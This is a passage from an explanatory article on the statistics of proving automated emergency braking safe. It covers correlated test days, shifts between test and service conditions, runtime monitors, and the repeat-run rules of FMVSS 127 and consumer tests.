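The car fails in about 7% of its emergency stops, almost entirely because of the 8% that happen below the critical friction. Suppose the engineers test it on one dry afternoon, on a surface with an average friction of 0.85, and it stops 299 times out of 299. They can claim a failure probability below 1% for that surface in that state. If those conditions make up 70% of service, the tests alone cannot rule out an overall failure probability of almost 31%, because the car might fail every time in the other 30%.

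Engineers also have to estimate f(μ). Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025) use 1,538 km of Finnish driving with an optical road sensor to build a grip distribution for each type of surface (*Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*). They weight these distributions by the probability that a camera image shows each type. Engineers could instead take the weights from weather records. Customers' own cars could also provide data. Ojala (2026) estimates friction along a route from recordings of ordinary on-board sensors (*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*). So far Ojala has validated the method only in simulation, and the recordings give information about friction only where the tyres slip enough to reach the limit of their grip.

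The weights must be shares of emergency stops, because shares of distance driven could be badly misleading. VTI's *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety* (2001) reports that accident risk on bare roads rises dramatically once friction falls below certain thresholds. Slippery roads therefore probably account for a larger share of emergency stops than of distance driven.

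### Counting days instead of runs

A test crew can't change the weather between runs, so runs on the same day have roughly the same friction. Suppose friction is below the critical value on 8% of days and stays constant within each day. The chance that ten randomly chosen days include none of these low-friction days is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%.

If the crew does 30 runs on each of those days, it records 300 clean runs. The calculation for independent trials gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate of a car that fails in 8% of its stops. The procedure has a nominal error rate of 5% but is wrong 43% of the time. Doing 1,000 runs a day would not change this figure, because the extra runs happen on the same ten days. The crew needs 36 days for a 95% chance of including at least one slippery day (0.92³⁶ = 0.05).

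The test days have to be a random sample. Ten consecutive days in July may cover little more than one spell of weather. It is better to draw the dates in advance from the whole year and test on them whatever the weather. If a crew postpones sessions when it snows, its sample will underrepresent snowy days, even if the original dates were picked at random.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that runs share, such as the car, its tyres or the stretch of road. Testing on 299 days at one track samples the weather well but covers only one asphalt surface. Müller and Müller's 2,080 stops, at one stop per point on each drive, correspond to 65 drives past the same 32 places. They provide less information about German roads in general than 2,080 stops at randomly chosen places and times would.

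### The effective number of trials

Friction usually changes somewhat during a day, so 30 runs are worth more than one trial but fewer than 30. To calculate how many, score each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the overall failure probability is *P*, each score has variance P(1 − P). Let ρ be the correlation between two runs on the same day, and assume that runs on different days are independent. The total for a day of *m* runs has *m* variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρP(1 − P):

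variance of a day's total = mP(1 − P) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would give only the part before the brackets. The part inside them is the design effect, and dividing the number of runs *n* by it gives the effective number of trials:

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 300 runs in ten days of 30, with ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 15.5 and the effective number of trials is about 19. Spreading the same 300 runs over more days makes a big difference:

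| Days × runs per day | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 2 | 78% |
| 10 × 30 | 19 | 14% |
| 30 × 10 | 55 | 5% |
| 100 × 3 | 150 | 2% |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1% |

The effective number of runs never exceeds the number of days divided by ρ, however many runs the crew does each day. With ten days and ρ at 0.5, this limit is 20, and 30 runs a day nearly reaches it. The best number of runs per day depends on costs. If setting up a test day costs as much as 25 runs, the cheapest plan at this ρ is to do only five runs a day.

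### The beta-binomial model and the problem of estimating ρ

The design effect corrects the variance, but an exact bound requires a model of how days differ. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, in which each day has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution between 0 and 1 with parameters *a* and *b*. The runs on that day then fail independently with that probability. The overall failure probability is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and ρ is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Days are much alike when *a* + *b* is large, but when it is small, most days have a failure probability close to 0 or 1, as one would expect of a car with a critical friction.

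Engineers can estimate ρ by comparing the variation between days with the variation within them. For *k* days of *m* runs, where pᵢ is the share of runs that fail on day *i* and p̄ is the average share:

B = m Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (k − 1)

W = m Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [k(m − 1)]

estimated ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W]

Suppose the car makes 30 runs a day for ten days, with no failures on eight days, 6 on one day and 18 on another. Then *B* is 1.12, *W* is 0.041 and the estimate of ρ is 0.46. If the crew had missed the worst day, the estimate from the other nine would be 0.17. Ten days are too few to measure ρ with any precision.

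With no failures at all, *B* and *W* are both zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the campaigns that look best provide no estimate of ρ. Engineers can instead look at a continuous measurement, such as the friction itself or the distance left in front of the obstacle. If daily averages of μ have a standard deviation of 0.15, and stops within a day vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, two friction readings from the same day have a correlation of 0.96. A correlation that high should make engineers wary of assuming a low ρ for failures, although the two quantities are not the same.

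The upper bound on the failure rate depends on the choice of model even when ρ is known. After ten days of 30 runs each without a failure, with ρ at 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 7.4%. A model in which the car never fails on good days and has one fixed failure probability on bad days gives 15% at the same ρ. Both models allow failures on up to 26% of days, but on those days the car fails in an average of 29% of runs in the first model and 57% in the second.

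The cautious option is to count only days, which avoids assumptions about ρ. If more than 26% of days would produce at least one failure, ten clean days in a row would have less than a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰ = 0.05). A run can fail only on a day with at least one failure, so 26% is also an upper bound on the failure probability of a randomly chosen run. This bound requires only that the days are independent and representative. By the same standard, claiming a failure probability below 1% requires 299 clean days, or about ten months of daily testing.

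### Sampling conditions at random

The car currently fails in about 7% of emergency stops, so no test plan can make it meet a target of 1%. Suppose the engineers fit a better sensor that recognises the obstacle at 40 metres, which lowers the critical friction to 0.27. They also restrict the claim to surfaces with a μ of at least 0.3, which excludes ice and new snow. They now have three ways to support the 1% target.

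The most direct method is to draw the conditions of each run at random from the permitted operating conditions. If each run has its own independently chosen day and place, 299 runs without a failure support the claim. The engineers don't need to measure friction or know how it affects braking, and the sample includes rain, glare and worn tyres about as often as they occur in service.

This design supports a claim only about the average failure rate across conditions. If packed snow accounts for 2% of stops, the 299 runs will include about six on snow, far too few to support a claim about snow alone. A car that fails every stop on packed snow would still meet the 1% target in a region where such stops make up 0.5% of the total. The claim also holds only for the mix of conditions sampled.

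### A separate claim for each friction band

Alternatively, the engineers can divide the permitted range into five bands, for example 0.30–0.45, 0.45–0.60, 0.60–0.75, 0.75–0.90 and above 0.90, and claim a failure rate below 1% in each. This takes 299 clean runs per band, or 1,495 in total. Each claim then has 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one of the five is wrong could be as high as 23%. To be 95% confident in all five claims together, the engineers need 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 clean runs per band, or 2,295 in total.

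The extra runs let the engineers make a claim that still holds in a different climate, because if the failure probability is below 1% in every band, it is below 1% for any mixture of bands. The conditions within each band must still resemble those in service. If the engineers know how often each band occurs in service and want to bound only the overall failure probability, 299 runs are enough, split among the bands in proportion to those frequencies.

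An even split also gives rare conditions a larger share of the tests, which may or may not help to find faults. Zhao and colleagues consider a fault that occurs in only one of *n* conditions. Dividing the tests evenly is more likely to expose it than random sampling if that condition makes up much less than 1/*n* of service, and less likely if it makes up much more. With five bands, an even split would be more likely than random sampling to expose a fault confined to packed snow, but less likely to expose one confined to ordinary dry asphalt.

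Sorting runs into bands is difficult when the road is slippery. *Roadway friction modeling*, a report for the state of Iowa, notes that different friction sensors give similar values when friction is high but agree less reliably when it drops. With bands 0.15 wide, a measurement error of 0.1 will often put a run in the wrong band. Runs within a band can also share a day, so a crew that does all 299 packed-snow runs on one cold morning has the same problem as before within a narrower band.

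### Testing only at the worst permitted friction

The design with the fewest runs puts every run on the most slippery surface that the claim allows. If the car stops in all 299 runs there, and lower friction is never safer, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1% on that surface and at every higher friction. They don't need f(μ) or runs in the other four bands, but they still need to test on enough independent days to represent how the slippery surface behaves.

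A good car can easily fail this test. At a μ of exactly 0.3, the formula gives a stopping distance of 36.9 metres, three metres less than the car has available. But on a surface that averages 0.3, with the same scatter between stops as before, friction would be below the critical value in about 15% of stops, and the car would fail them. If the engineers raised the lower limit of the claim to 0.35 and tested there, the car would fail about 0.1% of stops and have roughly a 69% chance of completing 299 stops without a failure.

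The more serious doubt is whether the assumption holds. For straight-line braking, the formula clearly supports it, and so does *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In 430 simulated runs over a grid of speeds and friction levels, the range of avoidable collisions shrank as friction fell, and when friction was below 0.3 the car could not avoid a collision at any speed. These results are weak evidence about real cars, though, because a simulator largely reproduces the physics its designers put in.

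With anti-lock brakes (ABS), stopping distance depends on the control software as well as the road. Bullas, Andriejauskas and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between connected and autonomous vehicles, and skidding resistance*, explain that a tyre grips best when it turns somewhat more slowly than the road passes beneath it, typically with 15–25% slip. A locked wheel grips less well, so ABS keeps releasing and reapplying the brakes to stay near peak grip. If the software handles a surface badly, the car could in principle need a longer distance to stop there than on a surface with slightly less grip.

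The worst surface can also be hard to identify. Müller and Müller compared their ABS stops with two standard road-testing devices. Readings from a pendulum that drags a rubber block over wetted road had a correlation of only 0.07 with dry braking and 0.34 with wet braking. A truck with an angled test wheel did better, at 0.61. An engineer who uses pendulum readings to pick the most slippery track could therefore pick the wrong one. Full ABS stops on the tyres the car will use are a safer guide.

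Cornering and braking draw on the same friction. On a surface with a μ of 0.4, a bend that uses 0.3 *g* sideways leaves only about 0.26 *g* for braking, so a straight-line test at the lowest friction isn't enough. The test also has to include the tightest permitted bend. The car may also choose different manoeuvres on different surfaces. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, strategies that included steering avoided 81% of collisions, compared with 45% for an emergency stop alone. A car programmed to swerve on good roads and brake on slippery ones would never swerve in a test at the lowest friction, so a fault in its swerving software would go unnoticed. For tall vehicles, the assumption that the lowest friction is the worst case can be false, because a lorry that swerves hard may tip over on dry asphalt but would slide first on snow.

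Rain is probably the most common exception, because it impairs the sensors as well as reducing grip. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that had to stay in their lane when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly. A controller that adapted to friction but not to visibility succeeded in all 18 runs on snow with fair visibility (μ = 0.2). On a wet road at night (μ = 0.4), it failed once in 18 runs. One failure is far too few to establish a difference, but the mechanism is plausible. The car followed too closely for the poor visibility, had to brake hard, and used up friction it needed for steering. A version that also adapted to visibility succeeded in all 18 runs in each condition.

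The improved braking car needs only 18 of its 40 metres to stop on a wet road with a μ of 0.7. But if heavy rain prevents the camera from recognising the obstacle until it is 15 metres away, the car will hit it, even though it would have stopped on packed snow in clear air. The engineers could test the worst permitted friction and visibility together, but they would have to assume that no milder combination is more dangerous. A few runs at intermediate levels could disprove that assumption but not confirm it.

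## When service conditions differ from the tests

Random sampling and testing at the worst permitted friction both tie the test conditions to the operating conditions. Many test programmes have no such link. Suppose the improved braking car, which recognises the obstacle from 40 metres, stops in all 299 runs on a mix of dry and wet asphalt. Its buyers then drive it over wet leaves, spilled oil and black ice, surfaces the crew never tested it on.

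The engineers can still claim a failure probability below 1% for the mix they tested. To claim anything about service, they need a further assumption about how far service conditions differ from the tests. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), a paper on using electric vehicles as energy storage, notes that, in general, provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without some connection between the test and service distributions. Two simple connections give short bounds.

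### Adding the total variation distance

Let t(θ) be the share of trials under condition θ, s(θ) its share of emergency stops in service, and p(θ) the car's failure probability in that condition. Then

service failure probability − tested failure probability = Σ [s(θ) − t(θ)] p(θ)

Only conditions that are more common in service than in the tests can make this sum larger. Since p(θ) is at most 1, the sum cannot exceed the total of s(θ) − t(θ) over those conditions. This total is the total variation distance, τ, the share of the test mix that the engineers would have to replace to match service. So

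service failure probability ≤ tested failure probability + τ

If leaves, oil and black ice make up 2% of emergency stops and the rest of service matches the tests, τ is 2%. The car might fail every time on those surfaces, so this method can't support a 1% claim with any number of runs on asphalt. If τ is 0.5%, the tests must show a failure rate of at most 0.5% to support the claim, which takes 598 clean trials. If τ is 0.9%, they must show a rate of at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995.

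### Multiplying by the density ratio

Engineers can instead limit how much more common any condition is in service than in the tests. If s(θ) is at most W times t(θ) for every condition, then

service failure probability = Σ s(θ) p(θ) ≤ W × Σ t(θ) p(θ) = W × tested failure probability

The engineers therefore divide the target by W. With W = 5, a 1% claim about service requires a 0.2% claim about the tests, which takes 1,497 clean trials instead of 299.

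Suppose packed snow makes up 1% of trials but 5% of emergency stops. About 15 of the 1,497 trials are then on snow. Fifteen clean runs would be unlikely if the car failed on snow more than 18% of the time. At that rate, failures on snow would occur in 0.9% of all emergency stops, just within the target.

For a condition that the crew never tested, t(θ) is zero. No finite W multiplied by zero can reach a positive share of service, so W is infinite and a million clean runs on asphalt would not help. The two bounds therefore suit different problems:

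| Difference between tests and service | τ | W | Clean trials for a 1% claim, using τ | Clean trials for a 1% claim, using W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow: 1% of trials, 5% of service | 4% | 5 | No number is enough | 1,497 |
| Leaves: no trials, 0.5% of service | 0.5% | Infinite | 598 | No number is enough |
| Both of these | 4.5% | Infinite | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Engineers can still handle the last case by combining the bounds. They apply W to the conditions they tested and add *u*, the share of service made up of conditions they never tested:

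service failure probability ≤ W × tested failure probability + u

With W = 5 and *u* = 0.5%, the tested failure probability must be at most 0.1%, so the claim needs 2,995 clean trials.

### Who supplies the size of the shift

The test results alone don't determine τ or W, because both depend on the mix of conditions in service. Somebody has to estimate them from weather records, older vehicles or judgement before the car goes on sale. The estimate is difficult even with data from both testing and service. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the probability densities.

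Data can at least show that τ is large. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used road tests by the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. They trained a classifier to guess which of two sets of recordings a driving scene came from. If its accuracy is *a*, then τ is at least 2(a − 0.5). The classifier's accuracy was 53.3% for different weeks in one region, so τ was at least about 6.7%. For different regions in the same week, its accuracy was 66.5%, so τ was at least about 33%.

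A safety claim needs an upper limit on τ, but this method gives only a lower one, since a better classifier might find more differences. After a single week, even the lower limit is too high to support a 1% claim using total variation. Total variation probably exaggerates the danger, because it counts every difference between the two sets. The differences Lu and colleagues found included more frequent U-turns, which may have no effect on emergency braking. Engineers could compare only the features that matter for braking, but they would have to assume that nothing they left out affects it.

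With enough data from service, the engineers could also reweight the test results, giving more weight to scenes that are more common in service than in the tests. Lu and colleagues used this method to predict how often driving would be uncomfortable in two later weeks, and their estimates were within 1% of the measured rates. The method requires that the tests include every kind of scene found in service and that the rate within each kind stays the same. It also helps little if the car had no failures in its 299 trials, because the reweighted failure rate is still zero. The engineers would still need W to get an upper bound.

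### Estimating the share of unseen conditions

Engineers have to estimate *u* for conditions that nobody has thought of, and they can do so from how often new conditions were still turning up during the tests. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

Suppose the crew tests on 60 randomly chosen days and logs the main road condition on each. Most days bring dry asphalt, rain or something else familiar. But six days each bring a condition that the crew sees only once in the whole campaign, such as wet leaves or a diesel spill. The Good–Turing estimate is

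chance that a future day brings a new condition ≈ conditions seen exactly once / number of days = 6/60 = 10%

To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 60 days at random and checking whether its condition appears among the other 59. It is missing only if the crew saw it exactly once, which is true of six days out of 60. The removed day stands in for a future one. (Strictly, this gives the chance of something new after 59 days, which is slightly higher than after 60.)

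The estimate assumes that test days and future days are independent draws from the same distribution, so sixty days of testing in Spain provide no information about black ice in Sweden. The estimate also depends on how finely the crew sorts conditions. A crew that logs only "dry" and "wet" will soon stop recording new conditions, while one that logs friction to three decimal places may find that every day is unique. The crew must also identify conditions correctly, because recording black ice as wet asphalt, for example, would make the estimate too low.

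The estimate from 60 days is also rough. Another 60 days could easily have produced three conditions that appeared exactly once, or ten, for an estimate of 5% or 17%. If no condition appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. To get an upper bound, the engineers can fix the list of known conditions after the first 60 days and count any later day with an unlisted condition as a failure. If 299 further days include no unlisted condition, they can say with 95% confidence that such conditions occur on fewer than 1% of days.

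To use either figure as *u*, the engineers must convert it from a share of days to a share of emergency stops, which may be more frequent on days with unusual conditions. If the share stays near 10%, they cannot support a 1% claim unless they can show that the car handles surfaces it has never encountered.

### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds and records its error on 99 occasions. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it has a 1% chance of being the largest of the 100. A margin as wide as the largest recorded error therefore has a 99% chance of covering the next one.

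This takes 99 runs instead of 299 because the guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over many campaigns, and in 37% of them the true chance of exceeding the margin is above 1%.

The robust version widens the margin to allow for a shift of at most *r*, measured as a distance between the old and new distributions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tested it in a simulator where a vehicle shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. They created ten environments in which the obstacles headed for destinations progressively further to the side, and trained a generative model on five of them. The model generates prediction errors to match the obstacles' observed sideways speed. They found that 500 to 1,000 of these synthetic errors were enough for a 90% target.

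When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, margins from the original environment led to frequent safety violations. Margins from synthetic errors without the extra widening also led to some violations. With the widening, the vehicle stayed safe in nearly all runs, and the margins met the 90% target in all ten environments.

But Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know *r* without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data in the new environment or, without such data, from the most similar environments they have. Four of the five environments left out of training lay between two used in training. A braking engineer might similarly use data at friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 to set a margin for a coefficient of 0.5. Justifying a value of *r* for spilled oil from runs on clean asphalt would be much harder.

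A guarantee of this kind can fail soon after conditions leave the range it covers. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a method that lets a robot decline to act when its options look unsafe, with a 5% limit on violations. The limit held when the researchers changed the objects or moved to a different set of tasks, but failed when noise exceeded the range used for calibration. The median violation rate was 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25, and 11.2% at 0.30. The researchers recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot should meet, which helps only if someone can predict that range.

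### Testing the finished system in deployment conditions

A change to the system can also shift the conditions it meets. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated a car overtaking on a highway with an oncoming vehicle. The basic controller had no collision avoidance, and the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. The researchers then added learned safety filters, which take control when they predict danger. A group of five filters cut that rate to 4%.

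Making a filter more cautious did not always make the car safer. A cautious filter takes over while the other vehicles are still far away, a situation that was rare in its training. One of the five filters, used alone, had a 22% violation rate. Tabbara and colleagues attribute the uneven results partly to this difference from training and partly to the small number of trials.

Their remedy is to certify the finished system on new runs, with starting conditions drawn from the deployment distribution. After *N* runs with *k* failures, they model the probability of staying safe as a beta distribution with parameters *N* − *k* and *k* + 1. The 5th percentile of this distribution gives the same limit as the Clopper–Pearson bound, so this certification needs as many trials as any other pass/fail test. Two violations in 50 runs, for example, give an upper bound of 12% on the failure probability.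 The method accounts for any shift the new software causes, but it assumes the engineers can already sample the deployment conditions.

### PAC bounds for unknown disturbances

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC bound states, with a chosen confidence, that a failure probability is below a chosen limit. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that engineers know a system's equations of motion exactly but not the distribution of the disturbances that push it around. From a random sample of disturbances, they compute a set of states that the system would not leave under any disturbance in the sample. The number of samples must be at least

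(2/ε) × [ln(1/δ) + m]

Here ε is the largest acceptable chance of leaving the set in one time step, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and *m* is the number of adjustable coefficients in the formula that describes the set. For ε = 1%, 99.9% confidence and 15 coefficients, this gives 4,382 samples. If the engineers had fixed the set beforehand, 688 would have been enough. They need the extra samples because they choose the set after seeing the data, much as a developer might tune a car using the same runs that test it.

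In an example with two variables, Wu and colleagues guarantee a 95% chance of staying in the set for five steps, with 99.9% confidence. The risk grows with each step, so over 100 steps the guarantee would fall to 37%. For a model of a jet engine, the method produced no usable set even when ε was 99%. A second method produced results for the engine, but only for one step at a time.

These bounds apply even when the shape of the distribution is unknown, provided the samples come from that distribution. They no longer apply if the distribution has changed since the engineers took the samples, so gusts recorded in summer would not support a claim about winter.

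### Checking that a new environment matches the old one

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether an earlier guarantee still applies in a new environment. In their main example, a simulated agent steers towards a waypoint that it can locate only roughly. They divide the area into 576 squares, collect 200 position estimates in each, and use these to put an interval around every probability in their model. They then prove a minimum success rate for any system whose probabilities fall within those intervals. For a new environment, they record 1,000 runs and, starting from a uniform prior, calculate the probability that its values also fall within the intervals.

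Four environments with no shift scored between 0.65 and 0.78, while ten shifted ones all scored 0. The score separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because counting failures would also have revealed the shifts. The agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5% in the shifted environments. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments belonged inside or outside the model. The score is also a median over the squares, so nearly half of the squares could match badly without lowering it much.

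Counting failures in the new environment would have given a stronger result than the verified model did. A thousand runs there without a failure put the lower bound on the success rate at 99.7%, while the model guaranteed only 58%. The model may still be useful for starting positions that the new runs don't include.

### Restricting the claim and monitoring the restriction

Engineers can avoid assumptions about τ or *r* by claiming less. They might claim only that the braking car fails in fewer than 1% of emergency stops on roads free of leaves, oil and ice. That claim is sound, but drivers will not always know when they have left the permitted conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) stress that safety guarantees lapse outside the operational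 design domain and that its edge is hard to recognise in complex environments.

A runtime monitor is software that checks conditions while the car is driving and makes it slow down or hand over control when they fall outside the claim. Let *e* be the share of emergency stops that would occur in excluded conditions, and *m* the share of these that the monitor misses. If the car always fails when the monitor misses and never fails when it responds, then

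service failure probability ≤ failure probability in permitted conditions + e × m

With *e* at 2%, the number of clean trials depends heavily on the monitor:

| Monitor's miss rate | Added to the failure probability | Clean trials for a 1% claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 299 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 373 |
| 25% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 50% | 1% | No number is enough |

A monitor that catches 90% of excluded conditions thus makes a 1% claim possible with a modest number of extra trials. But the engineers have to test the monitor too. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they could require 97.5% confidence in each part. The monitor would then have to detect excluded conditions in all of 36 encounters, and the brakes would have to complete 460 trials without a failure. The engineers also need a reliable upper limit on *e*.

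The 36 encounters can include only conditions that the crew thought of. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors may do well on the unusual data used to develop them and poorly on anything new. The cautious assumption is that the monitor misses all conditions that nobody foresaw, so the bound has to include their full share.

The hardest conditions to detect are those that look normal. Black ice can look like wet asphalt to a camera. A car can directly measure the limit of its tyres' grip only once they slip, and by then it may already be braking for an obstacle. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies a similar problem in machine-learning systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. When the inputs looked the same but the correct outcomes had changed, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

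False alarms matter too. Suppose excluded conditions make up 2% of driving. If the monitor catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of permitted conditions, about 73% of its alarms will be false. Drivers may start to ignore the alarms, or the manufacturer may make the monitor less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more excluded conditions. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying numerical detection and false-alarm rates before development begins. The car's response also needs testing, since Tabbara and colleagues found that taking control early can itself lead to unfamiliar situations.

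A restriction is easiest to enforce when it relies on a simple, independent measurement. For example, a rule against automated driving below 5 °C would exclude most black ice, and engineers can check a thermometer much more easily than a camera's classification of the road surface. However, the rule would also keep the car parked on many cold, dry days when it could have braked safely. No similarly simple measurement detects leaves or oil, so the manufacturer will probably have to test the car on them or count every emergency stop on them as a failure.

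## Repeated runs on the test track

In track tests of automatic emergency braking, testers fix the target, speed and surface, then run the same car several times. This is about as controlled as outdoor testing gets, so the calculations for fixed conditions apply fairly well. Regulators disagree about how many failures to allow. American consumer ratings have allowed two failures in seven runs, while a new American safety standard allows none.

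### The test and its surface

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set the new standard, FMVSS 127, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard applies to new cars and other vehicles up to 4,536 kg. In the main tests, the car drives towards a dummy vehicle that is standing still, moving more slowly or braking. In others, it drives towards a pedestrian mannequin, in daylight and in the dark. A run succeeds only if the car doesn't touch the target.

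NHTSA's 2023 proposal called for cars to brake from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h with some braking by the driver. The final standard kept 100 km/h as the top test speed. A robot presses the pedal in the runs that include driver braking.

The surface is dry, uniform pavement with very good grip and a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. The peak coefficient is the highest value a standard test tyre reaches as it brakes, so it isn't directly comparable with the averages from whole-car stops in Berlin. NHTSA adds in its November 2024 reply to manufacturers' petitions (Federal Register, 2024) that it will not test in rain or snow, or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility.

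Even a test specified this tightly allows some variation. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle parked one metre to the side of the test car's path. The original rule allowed the car to stray 15 cm from its path and the parked vehicle to be misplaced by 10 cm, so the gap could shrink to 75 cm. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade association, calculated that a narrow car would then have 0.15 seconds to react instead of 0.35. NHTSA confirmed the problem and changed the tolerances. Under the original rule, a car that passed every run at the nominal positions might have failed every run at the 75 cm gap, although both setups counted as the same test.

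### What each repeat rule supports

In 2024, a car passed a test condition in the US New Car Assessment Program, NHTSA's consumer rating scheme, if it succeeded in at least five of seven runs. In some conditions, slowing down enough counted as a success even if the car hit the target.

For a car that succeeds in 80% of runs, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of five, six and seven successes:

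21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.85

Under this rule, a car that fails one run in five has about an 85% chance of passing a single condition. The rule is stricter when a car has to pass in many conditions. If the car fails one run in five in each of ten independent conditions, its chance of passing them all is about 20%.

UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, starts with two runs of each scenario. If one fails, the testers may repeat it once, and the car passes the scenario with two successes. At higher speeds, a run can count as a success even if the car hits the target, as long as the impact speed is below a set limit. The regulation also limits failures across a whole category of tests, to 10% of runs in the car-to-car tests. This limit matters more than the two-of-three rule, because a car with an 80% success rate has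 a 90% chance of passing any one scenario but only about an 8% chance of failing four or fewer times in 40 runs.

FMVSS 127 requires the car to avoid contact in every run that NHTSA chooses to make, and it sets no limit on the number of runs. In their petitions, manufacturers asked that a car pass if it avoids contact in five of seven runs, in three of five, or in the next three after failing the first.

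The table shows how likely cars with different true success rates are to pass one test condition under each rule. The last column gives the lower bound on the success rate when we know only that the car passed. This bound is 100% minus the upper bound on the failure probability.

| Rule | True rate 50% | True rate 80% | True rate 95% | True rate 99% | Lower bound after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
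| Five of seven | 23% | 85% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| Three of five | 50% | 94% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| Two of three | 50% | 90% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 14% |
| One run, or the next three | 56% | 90% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 5% |
| One run | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| Ten runs, no failures | 0.1% | 11% | 60% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 runs, no failures | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.6% | 37% | 97% |

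The rules that permit a failure don't support a strong claim about any single condition. Passing five of seven runs is compatible with a car that fails almost two-thirds of the time. Even passing all seven puts the lower bound on the pass rate at only 65%. A car that stops half the time has a better than even chance of passing the manufacturers' last alternative, because it passes on the first run half the time and gets another chance if it doesn't.

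A rule that permits no failures can be weaker or stronger than a five-of-seven rule, depending on the number of runs. The lower bound on the success rate is 5% after one successful run, which is almost no information, and 97% after 100 successful runs. A test plan that permits no failures therefore also needs to specify the number of runs.

The number of runs also determines how good a car has to be to pass reliably. A manufacturer that wants a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure needs a success rate of about 99.9% per run, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, it would need more than 2,800 runs of its own without a failure.

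### What NHTSA and the insurers found

Nearly all new cars in the United States already have some form of automatic emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). But the promise covered low-speed systems, so meeting it is little evidence of how the cars would perform under FMVSS 127.

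In 2023, NHTSA tested six vehicles, with five to seven runs in each lead-vehicle condition. In the hardest condition, both vehicles were travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres (just over half a second) apart, when the one in front braked. According to the Federal Register reply, one vehicle avoided contact in every run of this test. Another avoided contact in two of five runs, and in the other three it hit the lead vehicle at about 5 km/h or less. That vehicle avoided contact in all the other lead-vehicle and pedestrian tests. It cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it for the new standard.

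With two successes in five runs, that car's true success rate in the hardest test could be anywhere from about 8% to 81%, using a one-sided 95% bound in each direction. If the other car's perfect record also came from five runs, the lower bound on its success rate is 55%. Picking out the best result afterwards makes even that bound less reliable. If all six cars succeeded only half the time, there would still be a 17% chance that at least one of them would succeed in all five runs.

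NHTSA used these results to argue that the standard is practicable, meaning that manufacturers can meet it by the deadline. Small samples are more useful for this than for estimating a failure rate, because a few successful runs show that a car on sale has the necessary sensors and brakes, but not that it would pass 100 runs. NHTSA's legal argument doesn't depend on such a car existing, since US law lets the agency set standards that force manufacturers to develop better technology.

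The manufacturers interpreted NHTSA's data the opposite way. The Alliance pointed out that at 64 km/h and above, fewer than half of the tested vehicles avoided the lead vehicle in every run. In pedestrian tests at only 16 km/h, cars failed in more than a quarter of runs.

IIHS results suggest rapid improvement. In its tests with a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, 10% of 2023 models avoided the target in every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models. Some of that increase may come from testing a different selection of models, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The test does not cover speeds between 70 and 100 km/h, where stopping is hardest.

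### Manufacturers on variability

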